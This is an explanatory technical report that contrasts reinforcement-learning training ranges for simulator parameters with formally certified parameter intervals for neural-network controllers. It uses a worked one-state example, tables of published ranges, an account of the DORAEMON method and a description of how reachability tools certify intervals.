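# Training ranges and certified parameter intervals for learned controllers

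## What is a training range, and what is a certified interval?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sets the motors, valves or brakes. To design one, an engineer needs a model of the machine, which includes quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the weight of the load, the friction in a joint, or the delay before a command takes effect. Engineers often replace the single best estimate of such a quantity with a range. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, and the training range is the range from which the simulator randomly draws the quantity's value. In formal verification, engineers prove properties of a finished controller, and a certified interval is a set of values for which such a proof exists. Both can be written the same way, such as "mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kg", but a trained controller can fail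 at values inside its training range, whereas the proof rules out such failures inside a certified interval.

### The closed loop, learning and proof

Control engineers call the machine, or the equations that stand for it, the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that change as it runs, such as angles and speeds. Its parameters p are physical quantities such as mass, friction or delay, and the nominal value of a parameter is the best single estimate of it. If time advances in steps, the plant has the form

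x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); p),

where u(t) is the command at step t. A controller π computes the command from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)). Putting this into the plant equation gives the closed loop, which is plant and controller acting on each other:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)); p).

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, also write the loop as one map from each state to the next. The map depends on p. A controller that steadies a light pendulum may let a heavy one fall, so calling a controller safe means little without specifying the values of p.

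The controllers at issue are neural networks, functions with many adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning sets the weights over many simulated runs, or episodes. At each step the controller issues a command and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that raise the total, called the return. Doing this on real hardware is rarely practical, as Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, explain: exploratory commands can drive the plant into unsafe states, and the necessary data are expensive. A simulator avoids both problems but brings in its own values of p. The difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine is the sim-to-real gap. (*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025)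 uses a stricter yardstick and compares the learned controller's value in training with that of the best possible controller for the real plant.)

Domain randomization is a widely used way to narrow the gap. The simulator draws a new p at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) gives the textbook form of a training range, which is a closed interval for each parameter, sampled uniformly. In its simulated moon lander, engine strength runs from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. *GzDRL* (2026), which trains a controller to balance a pendulum on a quadrotor, multiplies mass, inertia and motor time constants by separate factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and redraws the factors every ten episodes. The randomized controller earned less reward during training than one trained on fixed values (398 against 428) but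 more over 1,000 randomized test episodes (643 against 440), with a wide scatter in both. Engineers also randomize things other than plant parameters, such as lighting, texture and sensor noise, which the rest of this report does not cover.

Reachability analysis starts from a finished controller. Given a set of allowed initial states and a set of parameter values, the reachable set is every state that the closed loop can enter. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually larger. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, base their safety proofs on this containment. If the larger set stays inside the safe region, the reachable set does too. If the larger set extends outside the safe region, the result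 is inconclusive, because the closed loop may never enter the unsafe states. The program in the tutorial by Li and colleagues can therefore return "unknown" as well as "verified" and "falsified".

### Two statements about the same set

Proving that a controller works requires a specification, which is a property that the closed loop must satisfy, such as staying within a safe region for a given time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the formal languages for writing specifications, which add operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Verification proves that every behaviour of the system satisfies the specification. Falsification searches for a behaviour that violates it, but failing to find one does not prove that the specification holds.

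Now take one set P of parameter values, with a probability distribution D on it, and let J(π; p) be the expected return of controller π on the plant with parameters p. Domain randomization looks for the controller that solves

maximise over π: the average of J(π; p), with p drawn from D.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states the objective in this form. A certificate for the same set is the statement

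for all p in P and all allowed initial states x(0): the closed loop satisfies the specification.

The first line is a goal for an optimiser, and a training run may stop well short of it. Even maximising it perfectly guarantees only a high average, and the controller can still fail at particular values of p. Training also depends on the distribution of p, so the resulting controller may change if the simulator draws heavy loads more often, even though the set P stays the same. A certificate contains no distribution. The return in the first line is a number that may add up tracking error, energy use and smoothness, while the specification in the second is either met or violated.

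Robust control, an older branch of engineering that designs for the worst parameter value in a set, lies between training over a range and certifying an interval. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares it directly with domain randomization. The paper's randomized controller minimises the average cost over a distribution, while its robust controller minimises the largest excess cost over a set, meaning the cost above that of the best controller for each value. The condition "for all p" can therefore be part of a controller's design as well as its certificate, and the certificate does not depend on how the controller was produced.

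The certificate covers a set of initial states as well as an interval of parameters, and the initial states are easy to omit when quoting the interval. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, certify a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pendulum. Their plant is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with every entry of the matrices A and B known only up to an interval. For all pendulum lengths from 0.49 to 0.51 m, they prove that the linearised model returns to upright from every starting point in an ellipse of area 1.56 in the plane of angle and angular speed. They prove this by solving matrix inequalities, without computing reachable sets. When they widened the interval of lengths, the ellipse shrank, so "certified for 0.49 to 0.51 m" is incomplete without the ellipse.

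### The robust set

The robust set of a controller is the set of all parameter values at which the controller meets the specification from every allowed initial state. This set depends on the controller, the plant equations and the specification, and it exists whether or not anyone has computed it.

A verification method is sound if it returns "verified" only when the statement is true. A sound certified interval therefore lies inside the robust set. It is often smaller than the robust set, because an over-approximation of the reachable set can extend outside the safe region at parameter values where the true reachable set does not.

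Unlike a certified interval, a training range need not lie inside the robust set. The designer picks the range before the controller exists, and nothing in the learning algorithm forces the finished controller to work at every value in it. The training range may lie inside the robust set, contain it, partly overlap it or, if training went badly, miss it altogether. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) says that if the randomization covers the true parameters of the target, the controller will be able to perform there. That is a reasonable hope and often turns out to be true, but the training objective does not guarantee it, because the true value can be in the training range and still lie outside the robust set.

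All three sets are defined within a model. If the real gearbox has play between its teeth and the equations leave it out, a proof for every p applies only to a gearbox without play.

### A worked example

A plant with one state and one unknown number is enough to pull the three sets apart. Let

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t).

Left alone, the state grows by 20% per step. The parameter b is the strength of the actuator, which the designer does not know. The controller is a single gain, u(t) = −k x(t), and the specification is that the state returns to zero from any starting point. Substituting the controller gives

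x(t+1) = (1.2 − bk) x(t),

so each step multiplies the state by the same factor, 1.2 − bk. The state dies away exactly when this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, that is, when

0.2 < bk < 2.2.

Below 0.2 the correction is too weak to cancel the growth. Above 2.2 each correction overshoots zero by more than the previous error, so the state swings back and forth more and more widely.

Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1.1. Dividing by 1.1 gives the robust set, which is b between about 0.182 and 2.0, excluding the ends. Suppose also that training drew b uniformly from [0.1, 1.9] and that a proof covers [0.2, 1.95]. The factor 1.2 − 1.1b falls steadily from 0.98 at b = 0.2 to −0.945 at b = 1.95, so the state shrinks by at least 2% per step throughout the interval. This holds even if b changes from step to step, which is more than the specification demands. The whole robust set could be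 certified by hand here, but the example uses a narrower interval because a computed proof typically leaves out a margin near the edges, where the factor approaches 1 in size.

Since the certified interval must lie inside the robust set, a value of b can stand in six different relations to the three sets, and all six occur:

| b | Factor 1.2 − 1.1b | In training range [0.1, 1.9] | In robust set (0.182, 2.0) | In certified interval [0.2, 1.95] |
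|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.035 | yes | no | no |
| 0.19 | 0.991 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.00 | 0.100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.93 | −0.923 | no | yes | yes |
| 1.98 | −0.978 | no | yes | no |
| 2.05 | −1.055 | no | no | no |

The training range extends lower than the certified interval, into values where the loop is unstable, and the certified interval extends higher, to actuators stronger than any in training, so neither contains the other.

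The controller fails for b from 0.1 to 0.182, which is about 4.5% of the training range's width of 1.8. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) defines the proportion of stability as the volume of the stabilised parameters divided by the volume of the whole box, which here is the remaining 95.5% or so. At b = 0.1, the far end of the failing part, the state grows by 9% per step and is 74 times its starting size after 50 steps.

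The same gain on the same plant has a larger robust set under a looser specification. Suppose the specification only requires that a state starting between −1 and 1 stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. The state can then grow slowly without failing, so the lower edge of the robust set moves from 0.182 to about 0.150, and the failing share of the training range drops to 2.8%.

No fixed gain stabilises the system over the whole training range. Stability needs k between 2 and 22 at b = 0.1, and between 0.105 and 1.16 at b = 1.9, so no single k works for both. One gain can stabilise every b in an interval only if the largest b is less than 11 times the smallest, where 11 is 2.2 divided by 0.2. The ratio is 19 for the training range, which is too large, and 9.75 for the certified interval, which is just under the limit. A controller with memory could avoid this limit by calculating b from a single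 noiseless step, as (x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t)) / u(t), and then choosing k to match.

How much uncertainty a single gain can handle depends on which parameter is unknown. Fujinami and colleagues give a scalar example in which the actuator strength is known, b = 1, and the growth factor a can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8. A single gain stabilises every value in that range. An unknown a only shifts the closed-loop factor up or down, whereas an unknown b multiplies the gain, so when only a is unknown, one gain can stabilise any interval narrower than 2.

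*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certifies a neural network controller for a pendulum whose actual torque may be the commanded torque times any constant from 0.75 to 1.25. This constant is similar to the uncertain b, but in a full-scale problem. The controller was trained on counterexamples to the proof condition, without reinforcement learning. The interval is much narrower than [0.2, 1.95], but the plant is nonlinear, its torque is limited, and the certificate also allows errors that vary over time.

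Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, study domain randomization for linear plants with a cost averaged over an infinite run. Their convergence proof starts from a gain that stabilises every plant in the range, but no such gain exists for b in [0.1, 1.9]. Fujinami and colleagues note that under this kind of cost, a controller that fails on any part of the range with nonzero probability has infinite average cost. Every fixed k, including 1.1, would therefore score equally badly. Reinforcement learning normally avoids this problem because its episodes are finite. With k = 1.1, x(0) = 1 and ten-step episodes, the squared state at the end averages about 0.15 over the training range, which is a respectable score even though the controller is unstable on one draw in 22.

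## How are training ranges chosen, and how wide are they?

The range [0.1, 1.9] in the worked example was arbitrary. Designers of real controllers usually know something about their plant, but the ranges they publish differ considerably, even between similar machines.

The table below collects ranges from five studies. *From Experts to a Generalist* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate recorded human movements. *HiFAR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains another humanoid, the Booster T1, to stand up after a fall. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) trains a palm-sized quadrotor to hold a position and do backflips. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) trains a controller to swing a pendulum upright from a motor-driven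 cart. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) works only in simulation, on a laser whose uncertain parameter is the B-integral, which measures the nonlinear distortion a pulse picks up during amplification.

| Study and plant | Parameter | Training range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, humanoid | Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 | Uniform |
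| | Mass of each link | 0.8 to 1.2 × nominal | Uniform |
| | Control delay | 20 to 40 ms | Uniform |
| | Gains of the joint controllers | 0.75 to 1.25 × nominal | Uniform |
| | Centre of mass of the base | ±0.1 m | Uniform |
| Chen and colleagues, humanoid | Terrain friction | 0.1 to 2.0 | Uniform |
| | Torso mass | 0.8 to 1.2 × nominal | Uniform |
| | Other masses | 0.98 to 1.02 × nominal | Uniform |
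| | Joint stiffness and damping | 0.95 to 1.05 × nominal | Uniform |
| Gräfe and colleagues, quadrotor | Mass | ±10% | Uniform |
| | Inertia, motor dynamics, thrust and torque | ±20% | Uniform |
| | Centre of gravity | ±1 cm | Uniform |
| Xu and Tran, cart and pendulum | All physical parameters | ±10% | Uniform |
| | Three motor constants | ±5% | Uniform, widening early in training |
| Capuano and colleagues, laser | B-integral, range set by hand | 1.5 to 2.5 | Uniform |
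| | B-integral, range widened automatically | 1 to 3.5 | Beta, ending as uniform |

The narrowest mass range extends 2% either side of the nominal value, and the widest extends 20%. Friction ranges are much wider, with the largest value 2.5 times the smallest in one humanoid study and 20 times the smallest in the other. The G1's neural network issues 50 commands a second, so a delay of 20 to 40 ms is one or two control steps. The quadrotor simulator instead has a fixed delay of 8 ms, which combines the delays from sensor filtering, state estimation and radio communication.

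### Guessing and measuring

The simplest way to set a range is to guess one, train, try the controller on the machine and adjust. For the laser, specialists estimated a B-integral of about 2, and Capuano and colleagues allowed 25% either side. Xu and Tran tried three combinations of parameters and margins and tested all the resulting controllers in the lab, where only one worked. Each round requires a training run and puts hardware at risk. Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller, which they trained on nominal values without smoothing its commands, reversed the motor so violently that a wheel of the cart broke within about two seconds.

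Measuring the plant before choosing ranges, known as system identification, leaves less to guess. Gräfe and colleagues logged the motors' speed in flight with an infrared sensor and measured thrust and torque on a test stand built from a scale and a rotating arm. They found the moments of inertia by matching simulated rotations to recorded ones, then put margins around the results. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) likewise recommends first identifying the dynamics that matter for the task, then randomizing only the remaining uncertainty while keeping any dependencies between parameters. For delay, this means measuring the time from sensor to actuator on the robot and how much it varies, then reproducing both in the simulator.

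Measurements hold only for the configuration tested. The quadrotor weighs 44 g with propeller guards and 40 g without, which a 10% margin covers. But removing the guards also lowers the moments of inertia by between a third and a half, far beyond the 20% margin.

A designer must also decide which parameters to vary. Xu and Tran used a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a result each parameter causes. They simulated the uncontrolled cart and pendulum at 10,000 parameter combinations and chose three parameters with low to moderate influence: the inertia of the motor's rotor, its torque constant (torque per unit of current) and its back-EMF constant (voltage generated per unit of speed). They chose these over more influential parameters, where errors do more harm, because they already trusted the model. A separate controller for keeping the pendulum upright, trained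 without randomization, had worked on the hardware without adjustment, and they wanted to stay close to the dynamics it was trained on.

### Widening the range during training

Training on a wide range from the first episode can fail outright, so several methods start narrow. Xu and Tran increase the margin linearly from zero to full width over the first 100 or 500 episodes, regardless of the controller's performance. In one of their experiments, with four parameters and margins of 10%, the controller trained on this schedule swung the pendulum up in all 100 undisturbed simulations, while the controller trained at full width throughout never did.

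Automatic domain randomization (AutoDR), which OpenAI introduced in 2019 for a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, adjusts each parameter's interval according to the controller's performance. Each interval starts close to a single value. During training, the simulator sometimes sets one parameter to an end of its current interval, and the algorithm moves that end outwards if the controller scores well there or inwards if it scores badly. This takes a lot of training time. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, note that the original implementation spent half its training time at the ends of the intervals, and that an episode run there can help to update at most one parameter's range.

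Other methods learn the shape of the distribution. Mehta and colleagues fix the ends of the range and learn where to sample between them, favouring values at which the controller behaves most differently than in a reference simulation. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) instead fits a Gaussian distribution that favours plants on which the controller already does well. It penalises moving away from a reference distribution so that the range does not shrink to the easy cases.

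Intervals and simple Gaussians are poorly suited to describing an irregularly shaped set of workable plants. For example, a robot might cope with a heavy load only if its motors are strong, which independent intervals for load and motor strength cannot express. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. The algorithm rewards the flow for a high average return and a wide spread, and penalises sudden changes. In simulation, it matched or beat the simpler methods on the share of a large parameter box that the controller could handle, especially where the workable region lay off-centre. However, training the flow is sometimes unstable, so results vary more from run to run.

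### DORAEMON step by step

The method of Tiboni and colleagues, DORAEMON, turns the trade-off between width and success into a constrained optimisation. Its measure of width is entropy, which is higher the more a distribution spreads out. For a uniform distribution on an interval, entropy is the logarithm of the interval's width. Write ν for the distribution of plant parameters and G(π, ν) for the probability that controller π succeeds on a plant drawn from ν. The problem is then

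maximise over π and ν: the entropy of ν, subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α.

The designer supplies the threshold α, a rule that labels each episode a success or a failure, and outer limits for each parameter. Within those limits, each parameter has its own Beta distribution, a family that includes both narrow humps and the uniform distribution. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw K plants from the current distribution, run an episode on each, and label it a success or a failure.
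2. Update the controller on these episodes with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Estimate the success rate under the current distribution. If it is below α, search nearby distributions for the one with the highest estimated success rate. If even that one falls short of α, adopt it and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, choose the nearby distribution with the highest entropy whose estimated success rate is still at least α.

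Steps 3 and 4 need success rates for distributions from which the simulator has not yet drawn. The algorithm gets them by reweighting the K episodes it already has. For a candidate distribution ν′,

estimated success rate = (1/K) × the sum, over successful episodes k, of ν′(p_k) / ν(p_k),

where p_k is the parameter value in episode k. A success counts for more if ν′ would draw its parameter value more often than ν did. The estimate costs no extra simulation, but it can be too high, in which case the new distribution turns out too hard and the next pass through step 3 pulls it back. "Nearby" means within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, which prevents sudden jumps. The controller's input includes a short history of states and commands, so it can infer something about the plant it is driving and adapt, as the controller with memory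 could in the worked example.

Tiboni and colleagues tested DORAEMON on a robot arm that pushes a box with an unknown centre of mass to a target. They randomized 17 parameters, mostly joint friction and damping. In 30 trials on the real arm, the DORAEMON controllers succeeded 60% of the time, against 47% for the Gaussian method of 2019, 27% for AutoDR and 13% for training without randomization. The top two methods differ by only four trials, too few to show that one is better. Uniform training over the whole range from the start did clearly worse, with no successes on the real arm. None of the ten controllers trained that way learned anything useful even in simulation.

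### What a 50% success threshold allows

Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their experiments. They found that this value generalised well on a simulated hopping robot, and they also give a statistical reason for it. If success means a return above some threshold and at least half the episodes succeed, the median return is at or above that threshold, however low the other returns are. A few very low returns from impossible plants would reduce the mean but not the median.

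The final range can contain many values at which the controller fails. Suppose a controller always succeeds inside its robust set and always fails outside it. A uniform range that contains the robust set can then grow until its width is the robust set's width divided by α, or twice that width for α = 0.5. With the gain k = 1.1 from the worked example, the robust set is about 1.82 wide, so the range could grow to [0, 3.63], and the loop would be unstable at almost half the values in it. Real training would also keep adjusting the gain. With several parameters, the factor of two applies to the volume of the whole box. If the robust set were a box in 17 dimensions, doubling its volume would require only about 4% more width in each dimension.

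Some of the failures may be beyond any controller. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart on a frictionless slope, which has to hold itself in place with a limited motor force. No controller can do so once the slope's angle exceeds

arcsin(maximum motor force / weight of the cart).

If the motor can push with half the cart's weight, for instance, the limit is 30 degrees. A uniform range with α = 0.5 could then extend to 60 degrees either way. In their runs, lower thresholds produced final distributions with more impossible slopes, yet every controller learned to handle all the possible ones. On two of their harder simulated robots, however, performance fell late in training, and they suspect that exposure to impossible plants caused this.

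Capuano and colleagues apply the same threshold to the laser. The distribution of the B-integral may widen as long as at least half the episodes succeed, where success means that the final pulse reaches at least 65% of the highest peak intensity that physics allows. Within a few updates, the distribution had become uniform over the whole permitted interval, 1 to 3.5, so the outer limits stopped the widening before the success threshold did. The threshold ensures only that the estimated failure rate is no more than half, so the controller could fail throughout a 1.25-wide stretch of the interval and still meet it.

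The actual controller did better than that at the three values where Capuano and colleagues tested it, with ten episodes each. By a stricter mark of 80% of the ideal intensity, it succeeded in nine episodes at a B-integral of 1.68, all ten at 2.08 and four at 2.87. The comparable controller trained on the hand-set range of 1.5 to 2.5, which excludes 2.87, succeeded in ten, ten and two. The best pulse of every DORAEMON episode reached at least 75% of the ideal, so by the looser 65% mark there may have been no failures at these values. The success rate therefore depends heavily on where the designer sets the mark, and readers can't tell either the mark or the threshold from a published range of "1 to 3.5".

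### What width costs

Gräfe and colleagues measured the effect of range width on a real quadrotor. They multiplied all their margins by a common factor, the randomization magnitude, trained controllers at four magnitudes, and had the quadrotor hover for a few seconds.

| Magnitude | Mass margin | Thrust and inertia margin | Mean distance from target | Standard deviation of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
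| 0 | none | none | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | ±5% | ±10% | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | ±10% | ±20% | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | ±15% | ±30% | 71 mm | 0.055 |

Too little randomization reduced accuracy more than too much. With none, the quadrotor still flew level and stable but hovered well away from its target, mainly in height. Gräfe and colleagues suspect that small errors in the modelled mass and thrust caused this offset, because a controller trained on a narrow range is less robust to them. At a randomization magnitude of 1.5, the distance from the target grew again and the motor commands became almost three times as rough.

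Training over wide ranges is difficult partly because variations in separate parameters compound. The thrust command needed to hover rises with mass and falls with motor strength. At magnitude 1.0, mass varies by ±10% and motor strength by ±20%, so the required command ranges from 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 to 1.1/0.8 = 1.375 times its nominal value, a ratio of 1.8. At magnitude 1.5, the ratio is 2.5. A single network has to control all these plants without measuring mass or motor strength directly.

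On this evidence, Gräfe and colleagues recommend varying mass, inertia, motor dynamics and thrust by 10 to 20% in either direction, and by less or not at all for controllers that only need to hold the quadrotor's attitude. The figures come from one type of quadrotor and one carefully measured model. The reward stayed the same for every range, although retuning it might have helped the widest one. A conventional controller supplied with the quadrotor, using its standard settings, hovered 28 mm from the target, closer than any of the learned controllers.

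Wide training ranges hurt performance more on the cart and pendulum. The table shows in how many of 100 simulations each controller brought the pendulum near upright, along with the lab result. The disturbed simulations add noise to the sensor readings and commands, and vary the parameters slightly.

| Training by Xu and Tran | Undisturbed simulation | Severely disturbed simulation | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
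| No randomization | 100 | 83 | failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10%, gradual widening | 100 | 88 | failed |
| Four parameters, ±10%, gradual widening | 100 | 88 | failed |
| Four parameters, ±10%, full width throughout | 0 | 0 | failed |
| Three parameters, ±5%, gradual widening | 100 | 100 | worked |

Randomizing everything by 10% was barely better than randomizing nothing, even in simulation. In the lab, one of the controllers trained that way left the pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without bringing it near the top. Xu and Tran suggest that the wider ranges were unrealistic for a machine that always runs close to its nominal model. But their experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the successful controller had both fewer random parameters and smaller margins, and they trained no version of it without gradually widening the ranges. They treat the result as evidence from a limited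 set of experiments.

The best setting for the quadrotor included a 10% margin on the mass, but a 10% margin on every parameter was too wide for the cart, so a single rule of thumb for width is unlikely to cover both. Lee's general explanation for the loss of precision is that a controller that must work on very different plants tends to produce cautious actions that are acceptable on all of them, and it does so on the nominal plant too.

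### What a training range expresses

Some training ranges, though not all, closely reflect what the designer believes about the hardware. The laser range of 1.5 to 2.5 is an expert estimate with an allowance for error. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the robot, vary the torso's mass by 20% and the other masses by only 2%, which suggests they are confident about the limbs' weight.

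Friction ranges instead describe variation in the robot's surroundings. A terrain friction range of 0.1 to 2.0 covers the different floors a robot might fall on, so measuring the robot would not narrow it.

Other ranges are hard to explain as beliefs about a parameter's true value. When Gräfe and colleagues compared their model with recorded flights, they allowed for parameter errors of at most 2% in mass, inertia and thrust and 2 mm in the centre of gravity. For training they used margins five to ten times as wide. The model leaves out aerodynamic and other effects, and a controller that tolerates a wrong mass may also tolerate some of those omissions. The gains of the G1's joint controllers are a clearer case, because engineers choose them. These low-level controllers pull each joint towards the angle the neural network commands. Varying their gains by 25% exposes the network to joints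 that respond more or less stiffly than the simulator predicts, which explains the range better than doubt about the gains' values.

The training range that worked for the cart and pendulum included combinations of motor parameters that make no physical sense. In an ideal motor, the torque constant and the back-EMF constant are equal in standard units, and Xu and Tran list 7.67 × 10⁻³ for both. Drawing each from its own interval produces motors that the ideal model rules out. Lee warns that inconsistent combinations can make a controller learn the wrong behavior, yet the only swing-up controller that succeeded in the lab had trained on them. The range described the motor incorrectly, but it may still have helped by making the controller tolerant.

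DORAEMON widens the training range without using measurements of the real plant. The final range depends on the outer limits, the rule for success, the threshold α and how well the controller learned. A better learning algorithm could therefore end with a wider range on the same machine, unless the outer limits stop the widening first, as they did for the laser.

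## How does a reachability tool certify an interval of plant parameters?

A reachability tool certifies an interval of parameter values by tracking a whole set of states through one control period after another. At the start of each period, the controller reads the state and issues a command, which it holds until the next period starts.

### One control period

Most tools share the loop set out in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), whose tool has the same name. Let X be the set of states at the start of a period.

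1. Enclose the network's output: compute a set U that contains every command the network can issue for a state in X.
2. Enclose the plant's motion: compute a set F that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period, starting in X with a command from U.
3. Add F to the reachable set and check it against the safe region.
4. Compute a set that contains every state at the end of the period. It becomes the X of the next period.

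The safety check uses F rather than only the end-of-period sets because the plant could leave the safe region and return between two readings.

For step 1, the tool has to push a whole set through the network. Each layer adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The crudest method carries an interval for each number from layer to layer. Jafarpour and colleagues use a sharper algorithm called CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Chaining these lines through the layers gives two linear functions of the state that bracket the command:

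A₁x + c₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ A₂x + c₂ for every x in X.

These bounds show how the command depends on the state, which a plain interval for the command does not. They also get tighter as X gets smaller, which matters later for splitting.

Step 2 is hard because most plant equations have no closed-form solution, and for general nonlinear plants no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable. Jafarpour and colleagues keep a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, which together define a box of possible states. They simulate all the bounds as one system with twice as many variables as the plant. Each lower bound changes at a rate that is at most the smallest rate the plant equations allow for that variable on the face of the box where the variable equals its lower bound. Each upper bound changes at a rate that is at least the largest rate allowed on the opposite face. A single simulation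 then gives a box of possible states for every moment.

POLAR-Express uses Taylor models instead of boxes. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error. It takes more computation than a box, but it shows which final states come from which initial states.

Separate programs can analyze the plant and the neural network controller. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) needs only an interval reachability tool for the plant and a verifier that bounds the network's output. If both programs are sound, so is their combination, but it can still produce sets far too large to prove anything because information is lost when results pass between them.

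### An unknown constant as an extra state

The loop above takes the plant equations as known. To cover an interval of values, the tool can treat the parameter p as one more state variable, which never changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u; p), dp/dt = 0.

In discrete time, the second equation becomes p(t+1) = p(t). The initial set consists of all pairs (x, p) with an allowed x and a p from the interval. If no reachable pair is unsafe, the specification holds for every p in the interval. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from all initial state–parameter pairs, but it studies whether a safe controller exists rather than whether a given controller is safe. A trained network being certified still takes only x as input, because p is unavailable on the real machine.

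Each unknown parameter adds a dimension to the sets and can also make a linear problem nonlinear. The expression 1.2x + bu is linear when b is a known number, but when b is a variable, bu is a product of two variables and methods for linear plants no longer apply. A delay does not fit the scheme directly, because it determines when a command acts, not how strongly.

Another option is to treat p as a disturbance, an outside influence that may take any value in its interval at any moment. The framework of Jafarpour and colleagues accepts such disturbances. A proof for a changing p also covers a constant p, but it may be much harder to obtain. For example, suppose the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), with b between 0.2 and 1.95, receives the command 1 followed by the command −1. The state returns exactly to its starting point if b is constant, but can end up anywhere within 1.75 of that point if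 b may change between the steps.

Making b a state variable is not enough to prevent this loss. If the state starts at 0, it equals b after the first step, so the reachable pairs (x, b) lie on a diagonal line. A tool that stores sets as boxes has to replace the line with a square, which also contains the impossible pair x = 1.95, b = 0.2. The second step carries that pair to 1.75. To keep the line, the tool needs a representation that can express a relation between variables, such as Taylor models or zonotopes, which are the shapes that a linear map makes out of a box.

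### Losing and keeping a dependence

The scalar plant of the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) with u(t) = −1.1 x(t), shows what is at stake in a single step. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and b in the certified interval [0.2, 1.95]. A tool that bounds each term separately finds:

- 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2];
- u lies in [−1.1, 1.1];
- bu lies in [−2.145, 2.145], since the largest product is 1.95 × 1.1;
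- the next state therefore lies in [−3.345, 3.345].

Every line is correct, but the result proves nothing, because the new interval is more than three times as wide as the old one. Each repetition multiplies the width by 3.345, so the bound is about 175,000 after ten steps. The interval grows because the computation treats the command u as independent of the state x, although the controller computes u from x. Reaching 3.345 requires x = 1 in the first term and u = +1.1 in the second, but the controller issues u = −1.1 when x = 1.

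Keeping the two together gives the closed-loop factor from the worked example, 1.2 − 1.1b. Its absolute value is at most 0.98 for every b in the interval, so the next state lies in [−0.98, 0.98]. This range fits inside the previous one, so the same argument applies at every later step, and after t steps the state is at most 0.98ᵗ in absolute value. The one-step calculation therefore proves that the state converges to zero.

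A Taylor model reaches the same bound mechanically. Write b = 1.075 + 0.875β, where β runs from −1 to 1, and substitute:

x(1) = 1.2x − 1.1 (1.075 + 0.875β) x = 0.0175x − 0.9625βx.

The two terms in x almost cancel. With x and β both between −1 and 1, the remainder is at most 0.0175 + 0.9625 = 0.98 in absolute value. The terms cancel only because the polynomial still contains x and β as symbols when the tool combines them.

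This loss comes from interval arithmetic, not from neural networks. In *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) evaluate (x + 1)² for x in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 4], for that form. It gives [−1, 4] for the expanded form, x² + 2x + 1, because it combines x² = 0 with 2x = −2, which no single x can produce. How an engineer writes the plant equations can therefore affect what a tool can prove.

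Wang, Zhou and colleagues sort tools by how much of the dependence they keep. Some compute only ranges, first for the command and then for the plant, while others carry symbolic expressions through the network and from one control step to the next. Early combinations of plain interval arithmetic with plant reachability gave very loose sets, mainly because they ignored the interaction between network and plant. Jafarpour and colleagues recover part of this interaction for linear plants by substituting CROWN's linear bounds into the plant equation and adding up the coefficients of each state variable before computing any range, much as 1.2 and −1.1b combine above. They prove that the resulting boxes are never larger than those from their general method for nonlinear plants.

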